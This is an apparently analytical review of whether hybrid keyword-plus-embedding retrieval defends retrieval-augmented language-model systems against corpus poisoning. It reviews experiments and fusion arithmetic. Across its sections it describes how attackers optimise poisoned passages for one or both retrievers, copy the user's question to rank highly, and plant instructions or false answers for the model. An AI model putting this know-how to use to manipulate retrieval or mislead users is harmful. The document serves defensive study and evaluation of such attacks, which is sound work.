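| 3 | 122 | 31 | never | – |
| 4 | 183 | 61 | 21 | never |
| 5 | 244 | 92 | 41 | 16 |

Adding a third retriever roughly doubles the threshold for a poisoned passage that works on only one. But if the passage works on two of the three, the threshold is stricter than for a passage that works on one of two. A third embedding model therefore helps only if passages optimised for the other two fail on it.

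A genuine passage doesn't need to appear in every list to outrank a poisoned one. If it appears in i lists, i replaces m in the formula, so a genuine passage ranked 61st or better in any two lists outranks a poisoned passage ranked first in one. Adding retrievers makes it more likely that a genuine passage will rank this well in two lists, which may be a bigger advantage than the higher thresholds in the table.

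### Adding up scores

Weighted score fusion uses the size of each score as well as the order. BM25 scores have no upper limit and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the system first rescales each retriever's scores for the query to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

combined score = α × dense + (1 − α) × BM25

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives dense retrieval more influence. Suppose a poisoned passage has a raw dense score of 0.95, the best genuine passage has 0.78, and the lowest score in the list is 0.60. The poisoned passage's score rescales to 1 and the genuine passage's to (0.78 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 0.51. Suppose also that the genuine passage has the highest BM25 score, which rescales to 1, and that the poisoned passage shares no words with the query and gets 0.

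| α | Genuine passage | Poisoned passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.76 | 0.50 |

At α = 0.7, the poison beats a passage that is BM25's first choice and the best genuine match in the dense list. Below an α of about 0.67, the genuine passage wins. Such a large lead for the poison may be rare in practice. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested poisoning with the same formula, and the success rate of attacks optimised only for the embedding model fell from 38% to 0% even at α = 0.7.

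The poison's unusually high dense score also lowers the rescaled dense scores of the other passages. Without it, the genuine passage would have had the highest dense score, and so a rescaled score of 1 instead of 0.51. The differences between genuine passages shrink by the same factor, so BM25 has more effect on how they rank against each other. Suppose α = 0.7 and two genuine passages have raw dense scores of 0.78 and 0.70, and rescaled BM25 scores of 0.2 and 0.8. The first ranks higher without the poison, 0.76 to 0.63, but adding the poison puts the second ahead, 0.44 to 0.42. The poison can therefore change which genuine passages a user sees even when it does not reach the top results itself.

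Under this rule, unlike under RRF, a bigger lead helps the attacker. As the poison's raw dense score rises, the rescaled dense scores of genuine passages approach zero, leaving each with little more than (1 − α) times its rescaled BM25 score. If α is above 0.5, a high enough dense score puts the poison above every genuine passage. If α is below 0.5, the passage BM25 ranks first always outranks the poison, but other passages may not. At α = 0.3, any passage with a rescaled BM25 score above 0.43 outranks it, however low that passage's dense score.

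Lowering α has the drawback of raising the score of a keyword-only poison, which ranks first with BM25 and last with dense retrieval. Such a poison scores 1 − α, so at α = 0.3 it scores 0.70, the same as the embedding-only poison at α = 0.7. Equal weights limit what either attacker can gain from one retriever.

Bruch and colleagues prefer a different way of rescaling, which also happens to limit the effect of an outlier. It takes the lowest possible score as the minimum, −1 for a cosine and 0 for BM25, instead of the lowest score in the list. The genuine passage in the example then rescales to (0.78 + 1) / (0.95 + 1), or 0.91, and beats the poison by 0.94 to 0.70 at α = 0.7. The poison shrinks the differences between genuine dense scores by only 9%, compared with 49% under ordinary rescaling.

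However, much of that improvement comes from giving BM25 more influence. Bruch and colleagues proved that, for any single query, switching between linear rescalings like these is equivalent to changing α. In this example, the new method at α = 0.7 ranks passages exactly as ordinary rescaling would at an α of about 0.30, so an α recommended for one method can't be carried over to the other. The new method also needs a score with a fixed minimum, which a dot product does not have.

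Leaving out the rescaling is even riskier if the dense score is a dot product. *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (2021) adds the raw dense and BM25 scores. In such a system, BM25 may not offset the dense score of a passage with a very long vector. Bruch and colleagues argue that a good fusion rule should not let a retriever gain influence just by lengthening its vectors. They were concerned with search quality, but the point applies equally to the long-vector attacks on Contriever.

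A less visible choice is how to score a passage that only one retriever returned. Ma and colleagues give it the lowest score in the list from which it is missing, as does *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision*. Bruch and colleagues calculate the score it would have received. Suppose α = 0.5, the BM25 list runs from 25 down to 12, and a genuine passage again has a dense score of 0.78, with a BM25 score of 15. The poison's true BM25 score is 0. If the system calculates that score, it rescales BM25 scores over the range 0 to 25, so the genuine passage gets 0.6 for BM25 and outranks the poison by 0.56 to 0.50. If the system gives the poison 12 instead, the range is 12 to 25, so the genuine passage gets only 0.23 for BM25 and loses by 0.37 to 0.50. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference in ordinary retrieval quality between using the lowest score and not using it, so tests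 of relevance may not reveal the problem.

RRF also requires a choice about how to score a passage that is missing from one list. Bruch and colleagues estimate the missing rank by having each retriever rank all the passages that either one returned. If two lists of 100 share four passages, there are 196 in total, and BM25 ranks a poison with no query words last. With RRF's constant set to 60, this adds 1/256 to the poison's score. If the dense retriever ranks the poison first, a passage must then rank 38th or better in both lists to beat it, instead of 61st or better.

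### Accepting either list, adding them or requiring agreement

Adding ranks or scores is a compromise between a union rule and an agreement rule. A union rule accepts the top passages from either list, for example five from each. An agreement rule accepts only passages near the top of both.

| Rule | Poison high in one list | Poison high in both lists | Genuine passage in one list only |
|---|---|---|---|
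| Accept either list | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |
| Add ranks or scores | Depends on overlap and weights | Ranks near the top | Often loses to shared passages |
| Require agreement | Kept out | Gets in, with few rivals | Kept out |

Under the union rule, an attacker needs to fool only one retriever and can target the weaker one. When each retriever contributes as many passages as it would return alone, the union is at least as exposed to poisoning as either one.

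The agreement rule stops that attacker completely but discards many good passages. Chauhan and Agarwal measured how often only one of BM25 and a small embedding model placed a relevant passage in its top ten. This happened for 29% of queries in a set of financial questions, 25% in a set of arguments, 15% in a set of scientific claims and 7% in a set of duplicate questions. For these queries, a rule that required a passage to appear in both top tens would return nothing relevant. The rule would lose more relevant passages than these figures show, because the two retrievers sometimes find different relevant passages for the same query.

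Rewarding agreement also helps an attacker whose passage ranks highly in both lists. If two lists of 20 share only two genuine passages, but both contain the same five copies of the question with false answers attached, then keeping only the shared passages leaves seven, five of which are poisoned.

RRF also helps this attacker. By the same arithmetic that protected genuine passages earlier, a poisoned passage ranked 61st in both lists outranks a genuine passage that is first in one and missing from the other. The attacker therefore needs only moderate success with both retrievers, which a passage containing the user's question may achieve without any optimisation. If the poisoned passage is first in both lists, it scores 2/61, the maximum, and no genuine passage can outrank it.

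Some rules lie between adding scores and requiring the lists to agree. CombMNZ, an older method that Cormack and colleagues used for comparison, adds a passage's scores and multiplies the total by the number of lists in which it appears. With rescaled scores, a poison that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other gets 1. A genuine passage in both lists gets twice the sum of its two scores, so it wins if they add up to more than 0.5, whereas simple addition would require more than 1. Chauhan and Agarwal found that CombMNZ ranked relevant passages slightly better than RRF on all seven of their datasets, so the stronger preference for agreement need not harm ordinary search. They didn't test it against poisoning, and the multiplier would double the score of a poison that appears in both lists.

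### From web spam to rank fusion

Using several rankings to resist manipulation is an older idea than embedding search. In *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) wanted to merge the results of competing web search engines. One of their main aims was to resist spam, meaning pages whose authors had manipulated an engine into ranking them too highly.

Dwork and colleagues' argument depends on majority voting. They assumed that, for any two pages, most of the search engines that compare them put them in the order human evaluators would choose. A page that spams fewer than half of the engines will then rank below a good page on most of them. If the merged ranking respects these majorities, it places the spam below the good pages. If the page spams most of the engines, the majorities are wrong, and they accepted that no combination of those engines could defeat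 it.

Dwork and colleagues wanted merged lists to satisfy the extended Condorcet criterion, named after the eighteenth-century voting theorist. If the pages divide into two groups, and a majority of engines ranks every page in one group above every page in the other, the merged list must do the same. Their procedure for achieving this takes little computation. It inserts the pages of any merged list, in order, into a new list, and moves each page up past the one above it for as long as a majority of the engines that rank both pages rank it higher.

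RRF does not satisfy this criterion. Dwork and colleagues cite a 1974 proof that no rule can satisfy it if the rule gives each position a fixed number of points and ranks by the total, as RRF does. Suppose a poisoned passage is first in one of three lists and 100th in the other two, and a genuine passage is 50th in all three. Two of the three lists rank the genuine passage higher, but RRF gives the poisoned passage the higher score, 0.0289 against 0.0273.

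Majority voting offers little protection to a hybrid of BM25 and one embedding model. If a poisoned passage ranks first in one of the two lists, it at worst ties with the passages that rank above it in the other. A majority can overrule the retrievers an attacker has fooled only if they are fewer than half of the total, so overruling even one requires at least three retrievers.

Missing pages also weaken the guarantee. The procedure counts only the engines that rank both pages, so if a poisoned page appears in only one list, its absence from the others does not count against it. To correct this, an operator would have to treat a missing passage as ranking below every passage in the list. Such gaps were common in the data that Dwork and colleagues collected, which covered the top 100 results from seven engines for 38 queries. About two thirds of the pages for a typical query appeared in only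 one engine's results.

Their evidence on spam is encouraging but anecdotal. Across three queries, they picked nine pages that they thought ranked undeservedly high in at least two search engines, then merged the rankings with two of their methods. One page ranked first in one engine and 17th, 19th and 84th in three others, and the two methods moved it down to 77th and 93rd. All nine pages ended up outside the top 20. The researchers themselves decided what counted as spam, and they did not report how many good pages the same methods pushed down.

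Later work on rank fusion focused more on relevance. Cormack and colleagues compared RRF with Condorcet Fuse, a method based on majority votes, and RRF was better at finding relevant documents in all seven comparisons they counted. They suggested this was because one or two systems that rank a document highly can lift it above documents with broader but weaker support. This helps when those systems have found something the others missed, but it also helps an attacker who has fooled only one or two retrievers.

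## Does adding BM25 keep optimised passages out, even when the attacker targets both?

Adding BM25 to dense retrieval stopped all 50 attacks in one experiment, but in another it kept out only about one in sixteen of the passages that dense retrieval had let through. The first attacker tuned passages to an embedding model and ignored BM25, while the second built them from genuine passages that already ranked first for the question. When the first attacker targeted both retrievers, the passages got through every time, although that test used a much smaller collection.

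### Pairs of passages among security posts

Thornton ran the main test on 67,941 posts from the question-and-answer site Security Stack Exchange, using one of OpenAI's embedding models. The attacker knows the target question and the embedding model, or a stand-in for it, and plants two passages per attack, a trigger and a sleeper. The trigger carries harmful instructions after an innocuous opening. The sleeper is mostly legitimate text, with a few phrases that bring its vector close to the trigger's. Thornton used two passages because it is hard to make a single passage rank highly for the target question while keeping it out of the results for harmless ones.

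A program then replaced tokens to raise cosine similarity, as in the attacks on dense retrieval described earlier, but under tighter limits. It could change at most 15% of a passage's 300 to 350 tokens, and the text had to stay fairly fluent, as measured with GPT-2. Thornton's main metric is co-retrieval, which requires both passages to reach the top five.

Dense retrieval returned both passages in 19 of the 50 attacks (38%) and at least one of them in 36 (72%). Thornton then added BM25 by weighted score fusion, giving dense retrieval a weight (α) of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. No pair reached the top five at any of these weights.

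Thornton argues that the search for tokens raises vector similarity but does nothing for keyword matching, so BM25 ranks the passages lower because they contain too few of the question's words. This explanation is probably incomplete. The example trigger in the paper contains "bypass", "enterprise" and "authentication", which are the main words of the question it targets. However, these words are common on a computer security site, so BM25 gives them little weight, and many genuine posts presumably use them too. The poisoned passages may have ranked lower because many genuine posts also matched the keywords well, rather than because the poisoned passages lacked keywords.

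The result is weaker evidence than "0 of 50" suggests. Even if the 50 attacks were independent, seeing none succeed would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. They were probably not independent, because the paper describes three target questions, and in a pilot of nine attacks on the same collection, the outcome depended heavily on the question. Dense retrieval returned the pair every time for one question, never for another, and once in three tries for the third. The attack was also fairly weak. Most of Thornton's pairs failed before BM25 was involved, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages consistently ranked first when they targeted a single known question.

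A more serious gap is that Thornton doesn't report how often hybrid retrieval returned just one passage of a pair. Suppose it returned each passage 10% of the time, independently of the other. Both would then appear in 1% of attacks, so a run of 50 attacks would probably include no complete pairs, even though at least one passage would appear in 19% of attacks. A trigger that arrives alone could still do harm, since it contains the instructions. In a separate test, Thornton put poisoned passages directly into the input of five language models, in 15 scenarios. With both passages present, the attack succeeded in 7 scenarios on GPT-5.3, the most resistant model, and in 14 on Llama 4. It never succeeded with the sleeper alone, and Thornton did not test the trigger alone.

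### Fluent passages built from real ones

In *SilentRetrieval*, Jiachen Qian used one poisoned passage per question and counted the attack as a success if that passage reached the top ten. The attack starts from the genuine passage that Contriever, the embedding model under attack, ranks first for the question. A program replaces several tokens at a time to keep the passage's vector close to the question's without making the text too improbable. A language model then adds a sentence, in the style of the passage, that asserts the false answer.

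The resulting passages read much more naturally than the gibberish produced by token replacement. Their average perplexity under GPT-2 was 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine passages. Ten annotators flagged 14.7% of them as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages and 83.3% of passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method.

Qian tested the attack on 3,452 Natural Questions queries and a collection of 361,000 passages. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the poisoned passage reached the top results and the percentage for which the language model endorsed the false answer. The language model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is old and small. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each passage and reorders the results.

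| Search method | Top 5 | Top 10 | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.8 | 84.6 | 57.5 |
| Dense and BM25 | 68.1 | 79.2 | 52.3 |
| Dense, then a reranker | 62.4 | 73.2 | 46.8 |
| Dense and BM25, then a reranker | 54.7 | 67.3 | 41.5 |

BM25 lowered retrieval of poisoned passages into the top ten by 5.4 percentage points and into the top five by 8.7. This suggests it often moved them down a few places without removing them, so a system that reads only a few passages benefits slightly more. The reranker alone did better than BM25 alone on all three measures. Qian doesn't give the fusion rule or weights, so it is unclear whether a different setting would have done better.

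Qian's retrieval figures are open to some doubt. Qian reports exactly 84.6% for the optimised passage with no false sentence, with a standard one, and with a tailored one, and attributes the match to the optimised text that all three share. But each added sentence changes the vector, so one would expect at least small differences over 3,452 queries. If Qian measured retrieval before adding the sentence, the finished passages might be retrieved less often than reported. Without optimisation, a genuine first-ranked passage with a false sentence attached reached the top ten for only 38.2% of queries.

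That 38.2% is also relevant to interpreting the paper's high transfer rates. Qian added the passages made for Contriever to collections searched by five other retrievers, and they reached the top ten for 57.2% of queries on Cohere's commercial model, 61.4% on ColBERTv2, 64.7% on an older OpenAI model, 67.3% on BGE-base and 72.8% on DPR. These passages began as genuine text on the right subject, unlike token-replacement gibberish, so any competent retriever should rank them fairly well even without optimisation. Working out how much the optimisation contributed would require results for the unoptimised versions on each of the five retrievers, but Qian reports unoptimised results only for Contriever.

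### Why the results differ

The two experiments most likely got different results because the attackers started from different text. A passage that already ranks first for a question usually contains some of the question's words, and optimising it for similarity tends to keep those words or add more. It should therefore do reasonably well with BM25, and fusion favours passages that do so in both lists. Thornton's passages had to carry harmful instructions or disguise a connection to them, and they competed with thousands of posts by people discussing the same subject.

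Neither experiment tested this explanation. Qian doesn't report how the passages ranked under BM25 alone, or how many of the original words survived up to 500 rounds of edits. Qian could easily have checked the explanation using passages from a separate run, which started from text drawn at random from the collection and lowered top-ten retrieval under dense search by 22.1% from a baseline of 85.2%. If the explanation is right, adding BM25 should weaken those passages far more than the ones built from first-ranked text, but Qian tried them only on dense search.

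The measures also differ. Getting two passages into the top five is harder than getting one into the top ten, and a small drop in rank is more likely to prevent it. Under dense retrieval, Thornton's attack got at least one passage retrieved 72% of the time, close to Qian's 76.8% for the top five. Without the missing single-passage figure for hybrid retrieval, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the different measures.

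Other experiments also suggest that BM25 is a weak obstacle to text that reads as relevant. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), replacing the dense retriever Contriever with BM25 moderately reduced a poisoning attack's success rate on HotpotQA, to 67.6%. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) compared BM25 and dense retrieval on 55 queries, using attacks that plant instructions for the language model. Only one attack did clearly worse under BM25 at both positions tested, reaching the top five about 20 percentage points less often. For most of the others, the choice of retriever made no significant difference. Neither paper combined BM25 with dense retrieval, so the results don't show how fusion would affect these attacks.

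### Collections with few competing passages

Thornton repeated the test on Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and BM25 made no difference there. The attacker again optimised the passages only for the embedding model. In all 25 attacks, both passages reached the top five under dense retrieval alone and under hybrid retrieval at every weight. This test used a sample of 2,000 articles, but nine earlier attacks on the full set of 96,561 also all succeeded, by the easier standard of reaching the top ten.

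Thornton nevertheless records these attacks as 0% successful, because full success also requires "stealth", which the paper defines as a pair appearing for fewer than 30% of a set of harmless questions. On Wikipedia, pairs appeared for an average of 92% to 100% of them. The paper concludes that "the corpus itself is the defense", but that only makes sense if the attacker needs to stay hidden. If an operator adds BM25 to keep poisoned passages away from users, the defence fails completely, for harmless questions as well as the one under attack.

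The Wikipedia result fits the idea that BM25 keeps poisoned passages out by promoting genuine ones. An encyclopaedia has few articles about getting around a company's login system. Words such as "bypass" and "authentication" are rare there, so BM25 gives them a high weight, and the poisoned passages are among the few texts that contain them. BM25 and the embedding model then both rank the poisoned passages highly. On the security site, the same words are common, and genuine posts can outrank the poisoned passages.

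*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found a similar effect in dense retrieval alone. Its attack adds about ten optimised tokens to a malicious text and needs only query access to the embedding model. On most of the eleven datasets tested, one such text per question reached the top five almost every time. Collection size had no visible effect, and the attack worked as well on 5.4 million texts as on the smallest collection. Success depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine text matched the question. On MS MARCO, that text's similarity was as high as 0.82 where the attack failed and averaged 0.75 where it succeeded. The paper did not test hybrid retrieval and acknowledges that it could weaken the attack. If BM25's protection also depends on strong genuine matches, it would help least on questions that the collection covers poorly, which are already the easiest to attack.

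Thornton's last collection was the documentation of a large network security vendor, 156,777 documents searched with MiniLM. Passages written for other collections never appeared in the results, while passages optimised with the vendor system's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios. Thornton reads this as evidence that an attack prepared for one collection fails on another. However, the embedding model also changed, from OpenAI's to MiniLM, which could explain the failure by itself. Thornton calls the case, which has only three scenarios, illustrative. The reported results cover vector search only, so they don't show whether adding BM25 would keep the optimised passages out.

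### Optimising for both retrievers

An attacker who knows that a system uses BM25 can include it in the objective. In Thornton's joint attack, the program searches for tokens that raise

α × cosine similarity to the question + (1 − α) × keyword overlap with the question

and it favours words from the question when it proposes replacements. The formula uses the same α as the hybrid system, so the attacker apparently knows the fusion weight too. The second term is a simple measure of shared words and not the full BM25 formula, but it was enough. The finished passages had an average overlap of 1.00, the maximum, and a cosine similarity of between 0.81 and 0.84.

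Thornton ran 25 trials, five scenarios with five random starts each. Hybrid retrieval returned both passages in all 25, at all three weights.

The paper's abstract and conclusion instead compare the joint attack's 20–44% success rate with the 38% for dense retrieval, although the 38% measures only co-retrieval and the 20–44% also requires stealth. The comparison makes hybrid retrieval look roughly as good as dense retrieval or better, even against this attacker. The table shows both measures for each test, along with two tests that Thornton did not run.

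| Attack and search method | Documents | Both passages retrieved | Retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only, on dense | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Embedding only, on hybrid | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Joint, on hybrid, α = 0.7 | 2,000 | 100% | 20% |
| Joint, on hybrid, α = 0.5 | 2,000 | 100% | 36% |
| Joint, on hybrid, α = 0.3 | 2,000 | 100% | 44% |
| Joint, on dense | 2,000 | not tested | not tested |
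| Embedding only, on hybrid | 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

The joint attack on hybrid retrieval did better than the original attack on dense retrieval by both measures, with 100% versus 38% on one and 20–44% versus 6% on the other. These results give no evidence that adding BM25 left an attacker who targets both retrievers worse off.

The results also don't show that BM25 made things worse, because the collections differed so much in size. The joint attack was tested on 2,000 security posts, about 3% of the full set. Suppose 100 posts in the full collection would outrank both poisoned passages. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about three of them on average, and both passages would reach the top five if it contained three or fewer. An attack that fails badly on the full collection could therefore succeed about two times in three on the sample.

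The scaling test in *SilentRetrieval* may be compatible with this, even though top-ten retrieval fell only from 86.4% to 74.2% when Qian enlarged the collection from 100,000 to 21 million passages. Most of the new passages were probably irrelevant to the questions, because from 361,000 passages upwards Qian kept the same core, which already held the closest competing passages for each question, and added a general sample of Wikipedia. Cutting a specialist collection to 3% of its size, by contrast, removes relevant passages too.

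The two tests missing from the table would largely answer the question. Running the joint passages on dense retrieval alone would show whether BM25 had any effect on them. Running the embedding-only passages on the small hybrid system would show whether the original defence still works with so few genuine posts. That defence did not work on the Wikipedia sample of the same size.

The stealth figures are hard to extrapolate to a larger collection for the same reason. Poisoned passages also turn up more often for harmless questions when there are few genuine posts competing with them, and they did so at an average rate of between 39% and 54% in the joint test. In the full collection, the pairs would probably appear less often for the target question but would also be stealthier, so the combined rate could rise or fall. The baseline is also uncertain, because the paper reports stealth under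 dense retrieval as 62% in one table and 48% in another.

Stealth, as Thornton defines it, may not help an attacker avoid detection. The paper's best detection method divides how often a document appears for sensitive questions by how often it appears for sensitive and harmless questions combined. A passage that appears only for the target question scores 1, the most suspicious value, and one that appears equally often for both kinds of question scores 0.5. So passing the stealth test raises a passage's suspicion score. A passage that appears everywhere may attract complaints, but only after it has reached users. Co-retrieval is the more useful measure for an operator who wants to know whether BM25 keeps poison out of the results.

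*SilentRetrieval* partly tests the same idea, on the full 361,000 passages. Qian adapted the attack to a system with dense retrieval, BM25 and a reranker by adding the reranker's score and a small keyword term to the objective. This raised top-ten retrieval from 67.3% to 71.6%, and the share of queries for which the language model endorsed the false answer from 41.5% to 44.1%. On this evidence, adapting the attack regained only about a quarter of what it had lost to the combined defences.

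Against the original attack, adding BM25 to the reranked system lowered top-ten retrieval of optimised passages by 5.9 percentage points, from 73.2% to 67.3%. When the attacker adapted to each system in turn, adding BM25 lowered it by 7.8 points, from 79.4% to 71.6%. This is the best available evidence that BM25 can hinder an attacker who plans for it. However, the keyword term was one of several competing aims in the attack, and Qian describes it as lightweight, so an attacker who gave it more weight might do better. There was also no adaptive test against BM25 and dense retrieval without the reranker.

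Research on rerankers shows a similar pattern. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that many passages optimised for dense retrieval lost much of their effect once a reranker reordered the results. Their own attack, which optimises for both stages and for how a system splits documents, did substantially better. A second ranking method may therefore stop passages optimised only for the first and still fail against passages optimised for both.

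### The keyword test

Another of Thornton's experiments seems to contradict the result of the joint attack. Before trying joint optimisation, Thornton added keywords directly to the poisoned passages at five densities, from 1% to 15% of the tokens, and tested each density with five hybrid weights. The keywords came from several sources, including the question, the vocabulary of the attack's subject and random samples of the collection. Hybrid retrieval did not return both passages in any of the 25 configurations.

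At the highest density, a 300-token passage has room for 45 added words, enough to include every word of a short question several times. With the question's words in both passages, BM25 should have ranked them fairly high, and the joint attack succeeded every time with passages that contained all of those words. Thornton attributes the failure to keywords making a passage easier to detect, because they raise its keyword density and make it appear mostly for sensitive questions. That might explain why an operator would catch the passages, but not why the search failed to return them, since a passage can only appear for sensitive questions if the search returns it.

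The paper does not explain why the two results differ. Collection size could be the reason if the keyword test used all 67,941 posts, which the paper does not specify. Alternatively, inserting words into a finished passage may have moved its vector away from the question, so that it scored higher with BM25 but lower with dense retrieval. The joint attack would avoid this by optimising for both retrievers together. Some of the failures are easier to explain, because random words from the collection would not help with BM25.

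The dates suggest how the inconsistency arose. The first version of Thornton's paper, from December 2025, included the keyword test but no joint attack. The project's code repository, described by Thornton (2025) in *Corpus-Dependent RAG Poisoning*, lists the joint attack among the additions of March 2026. Thornton did not drop or revise the earlier result after adding the later one. Where they conflict, the joint result deserves more weight as a warning, because an attacker needs only one method that works, and the keyword result shows at most that a clumsy attempt can fail.

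### How much harder the attack becomes

Thornton concludes that hybrid retrieval "significantly raises the attack bar" but is not an absolute defence. It stopped the attack that researchers have studied most, which is optimised only for an embedding model. To get around it, an attacker also has to target two retrievers at once, and the resulting passages often show up where the attacker doesn't want them.

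The first point has some merit. Strong attacks that target only embeddings are still appearing, including the one in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, and they may well fail against a hybrid system if reused unchanged. In a specialist collection with plenty of genuine text on each subject, BM25 probably keeps out many of the passages these attacks produce, with little burden on the operator.

The second point is weaker, because targeting BM25 takes little extra knowledge or effort. Thornton's attacker already knew the target question, and the joint attack mostly adds that question's words. It needed 80 search steps per document, compared with 100 for the original attack. In *SilentRetrieval*, adapting to both BM25 and the reranker took 51 minutes per passage, compared with 42 for the reranker alone. The attacker must know or guess that the system uses BM25, but several widely used search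 products offer hybrid retrieval as standard. A wrong guess also doesn't weaken the attack, since adding the question's words tends to raise similarity in dense retrieval too.

The third point depends on the stealth condition, which matters to an attacker who wants a passage to stay in a collection for months, but much less to one who only wants to change the answer to a single question before anyone notices.

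The joint results also fit poorly with Thornton's advice to set α at 0.5 or lower. The embedding-only attack failed completely at 0.7 too, so that experiment gives no reason to prefer a lower value. By the paper's measure of full success, the joint attack did best at 0.3 and worst at 0.7. Thornton attributes this to BM25 being more vulnerable to passages full of keywords. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. Across 432 configurations, passages containing the question and its key terms reached the results about four percentage points more often under BM25 than under a dense retriever.

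But that can't be what happened in Thornton's test, because the search returned both passages every time at every weight. The only effect of more weight on BM25 was that they appeared less often for harmless questions, presumably because those questions share fewer words with the target. The gap is also small, at 11 stealthy pairs of 25 against 5, and could easily be due to chance. The advice to keep α at or below 0.5 was already in the December version, before Thornton had tested an attacker who targeted BM25.

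## Does hybrid retrieval stop passages that repeat the user's question?

Hybrid retrieval gives little or no protection against a passage that contains the user's question. Such a passage matches the question in both wording and meaning, so it tends to rank highly in both the keyword and semantic search results. In the most direct test, at least one such passage reached the top ten for every query in one collection and for 91% of queries in another. Filters that look for copied questions do much better, but some remove many genuine results, and these filters can miss passages that copy only part of the question or none of it.

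### Why one copy is enough

Because of saturation, an attacker hardly needs to repeat any words. In a passage of average length, with k₁ at 1.2, the first occurrence of a word scores 1.0 times the word's weight, and further repetition can raise that to at most 2.2 times. A passage that contains the question once therefore scores the full weight of every word in the question. A genuine passage that lacks some of those words can match that score only by repeating the others.

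Suppose a question has ten words of equal weight and every passage is of average length. A passage that copies the question scores 10. To beat it, a genuine passage with eight of the words must use each of them twice. One with six must use each four times, and one with five must use each 13 times. A genuine passage with only four of the words cannot beat the copy, because its score is limited to 4 × 2.2, or 8.8.

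Short passages score even higher. A passage that contains only the question is usually far shorter than average. With b at 0.75, a single occurrence of a word in a very short passage scores up to 1.69, and a passage of average length would need four occurrences to score as much.

Repeating the user's query in a poisoned passage is least effective when the query is very short. If the query is a single word, many genuine passages also contain it, and those that use it repeatedly can outrank a poisoned passage that uses it once.

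Many dense retrievers use the same network to encode questions and passages. Unless the system adds an instruction to one of them, a passage that contains only the question gets the same vector as the question, and so the highest possible cosine similarity. Adding false text moves the passage's vector away from the question's, but usually not far enough to keep the passage from being retrieved, as the results of Zou and colleagues showed. Rank fusion then scores the passage highly because it ranks well in both lists.

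### The test on scientific and medical collections

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, ran 623 queries against two small collections. SciFact has 5,183 documents and 300 queries, which are scientific claims, and NFCorpus has 3,633 medical documents and 323 queries. For each query, they added five passages, each made of the full query and an unrelated instruction to a language model, such as to translate a text. They tested each query separately, so the poisoned passages never made up more than 0.14% of the collection.

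Their hybrid merged the top 100 results from BM25 and from latent semantic analysis (LSA) using reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) with the usual constant of 60. LSA, a method from 1990, uses the documents words appear in to find related words, and represents each text as a short vector. The researchers also tested BGE-small, a modern embedding model, but only on its own. The table gives the percentage of queries with at least one of the five passages in the top ten.

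| Search method | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100 | 87.6 |
| LSA | 100 | 82.4 |
| BM25 and LSA, fused | 100 | 91.0 |
| BGE-small | 100 | 98.8 |

On NFCorpus, the hybrid was easier to poison than BM25 or LSA alone. It returned a poisoned passage for at least 11 queries where BM25 ranked all five poisoned passages below the top ten. When the two lists share few documents, a passage near the top of one can reach the fused top ten even if the other ranks it poorly. For these passages, fusion worked more like accepting the top results from either list than requiring both lists to agree.

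Sung and colleagues also replaced the instruction with snippets of irrelevant documents from the same collection, which should pull a passage's vector towards other medical subjects. Retrieval success on NFCorpus fell by 13.3 percentage points under LSA but by only 3.4 under the hybrid. The attack damaged BM25's rankings about as much with the snippets as with the instruction, so the copied query probably kept the passages high in BM25's list, which made up for their lower places in LSA's.

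BM25 kept out some of the copies on NFCorpus and none on SciFact, most likely because of query length. Without very short and very common words, NFCorpus queries average 2.5 words and SciFact queries average 8.3. A medical document can easily contain both words of a two-word query several times, but very few documents contain all the words of a long scientific claim.

With one poisoned passage per query instead of five, retrieval success under the hybrid was still 100% on SciFact and 88.9% on NFCorpus, which is slightly more than five passages achieved against BM25 alone. The extra passages mainly displaced genuine results. On SciFact, ranking quality (nDCG@10, on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.465 without an attack to 0.328 with one passage and 0.183 with five. Even with five, at least one relevant document stayed in the top ten for 54.7% of the queries, compared with 66.3% before the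 attack. A language model would therefore often receive poisoned passages alongside genuine evidence, but the study did not test what the model would answer.

Sung and colleagues also put the passages for all the queries into the collection at once, so 22% of SciFact and 31% of NFCorpus was poisoned. The hybrid then returned a passage written for the query every time on both collections. However, the NFCorpus figure for BM25 rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, which is hard to explain because they say they kept BM25's word weights fixed. With fixed weights, extra passages can only push existing ones down, apart from ties. The results for one query at a time are more reliable and closer to a real attack.

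### Knowing only a few of the words

An attacker often has to guess what users will ask, so Sung and colleagues also tested passages that contained only two or four words from the query, chosen at random. Two words cover most of a typical NFCorpus query, so the results there are weak evidence about attackers with partial knowledge. The 162 SciFact queries with at least eight main words are a better test. With two words, about a fifth of the query, a poisoned passage reached the hybrid's top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, about two fifths of the query, this rose to 89.5%.

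Copying four words out of ten from the query can succeed because the passage only has to outrank the tenth-best genuine document, and in a collection of about 5,000 abstracts, few documents are likely to contain four particular words from one claim. A collection of millions would have many more of them, so partial copies would probably do worse there. Full copies of long questions should be affected much less, since even a very large collection has few passages that contain every word.

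The words in this test also came from the actual query. A real attacker might guess the subject but choose a synonym, which would add nothing to the passage's BM25 score. Keyword search may therefore help more against an attacker who knows the topic but not the wording, though the study did not test this.

### How far the results apply to modern hybrids

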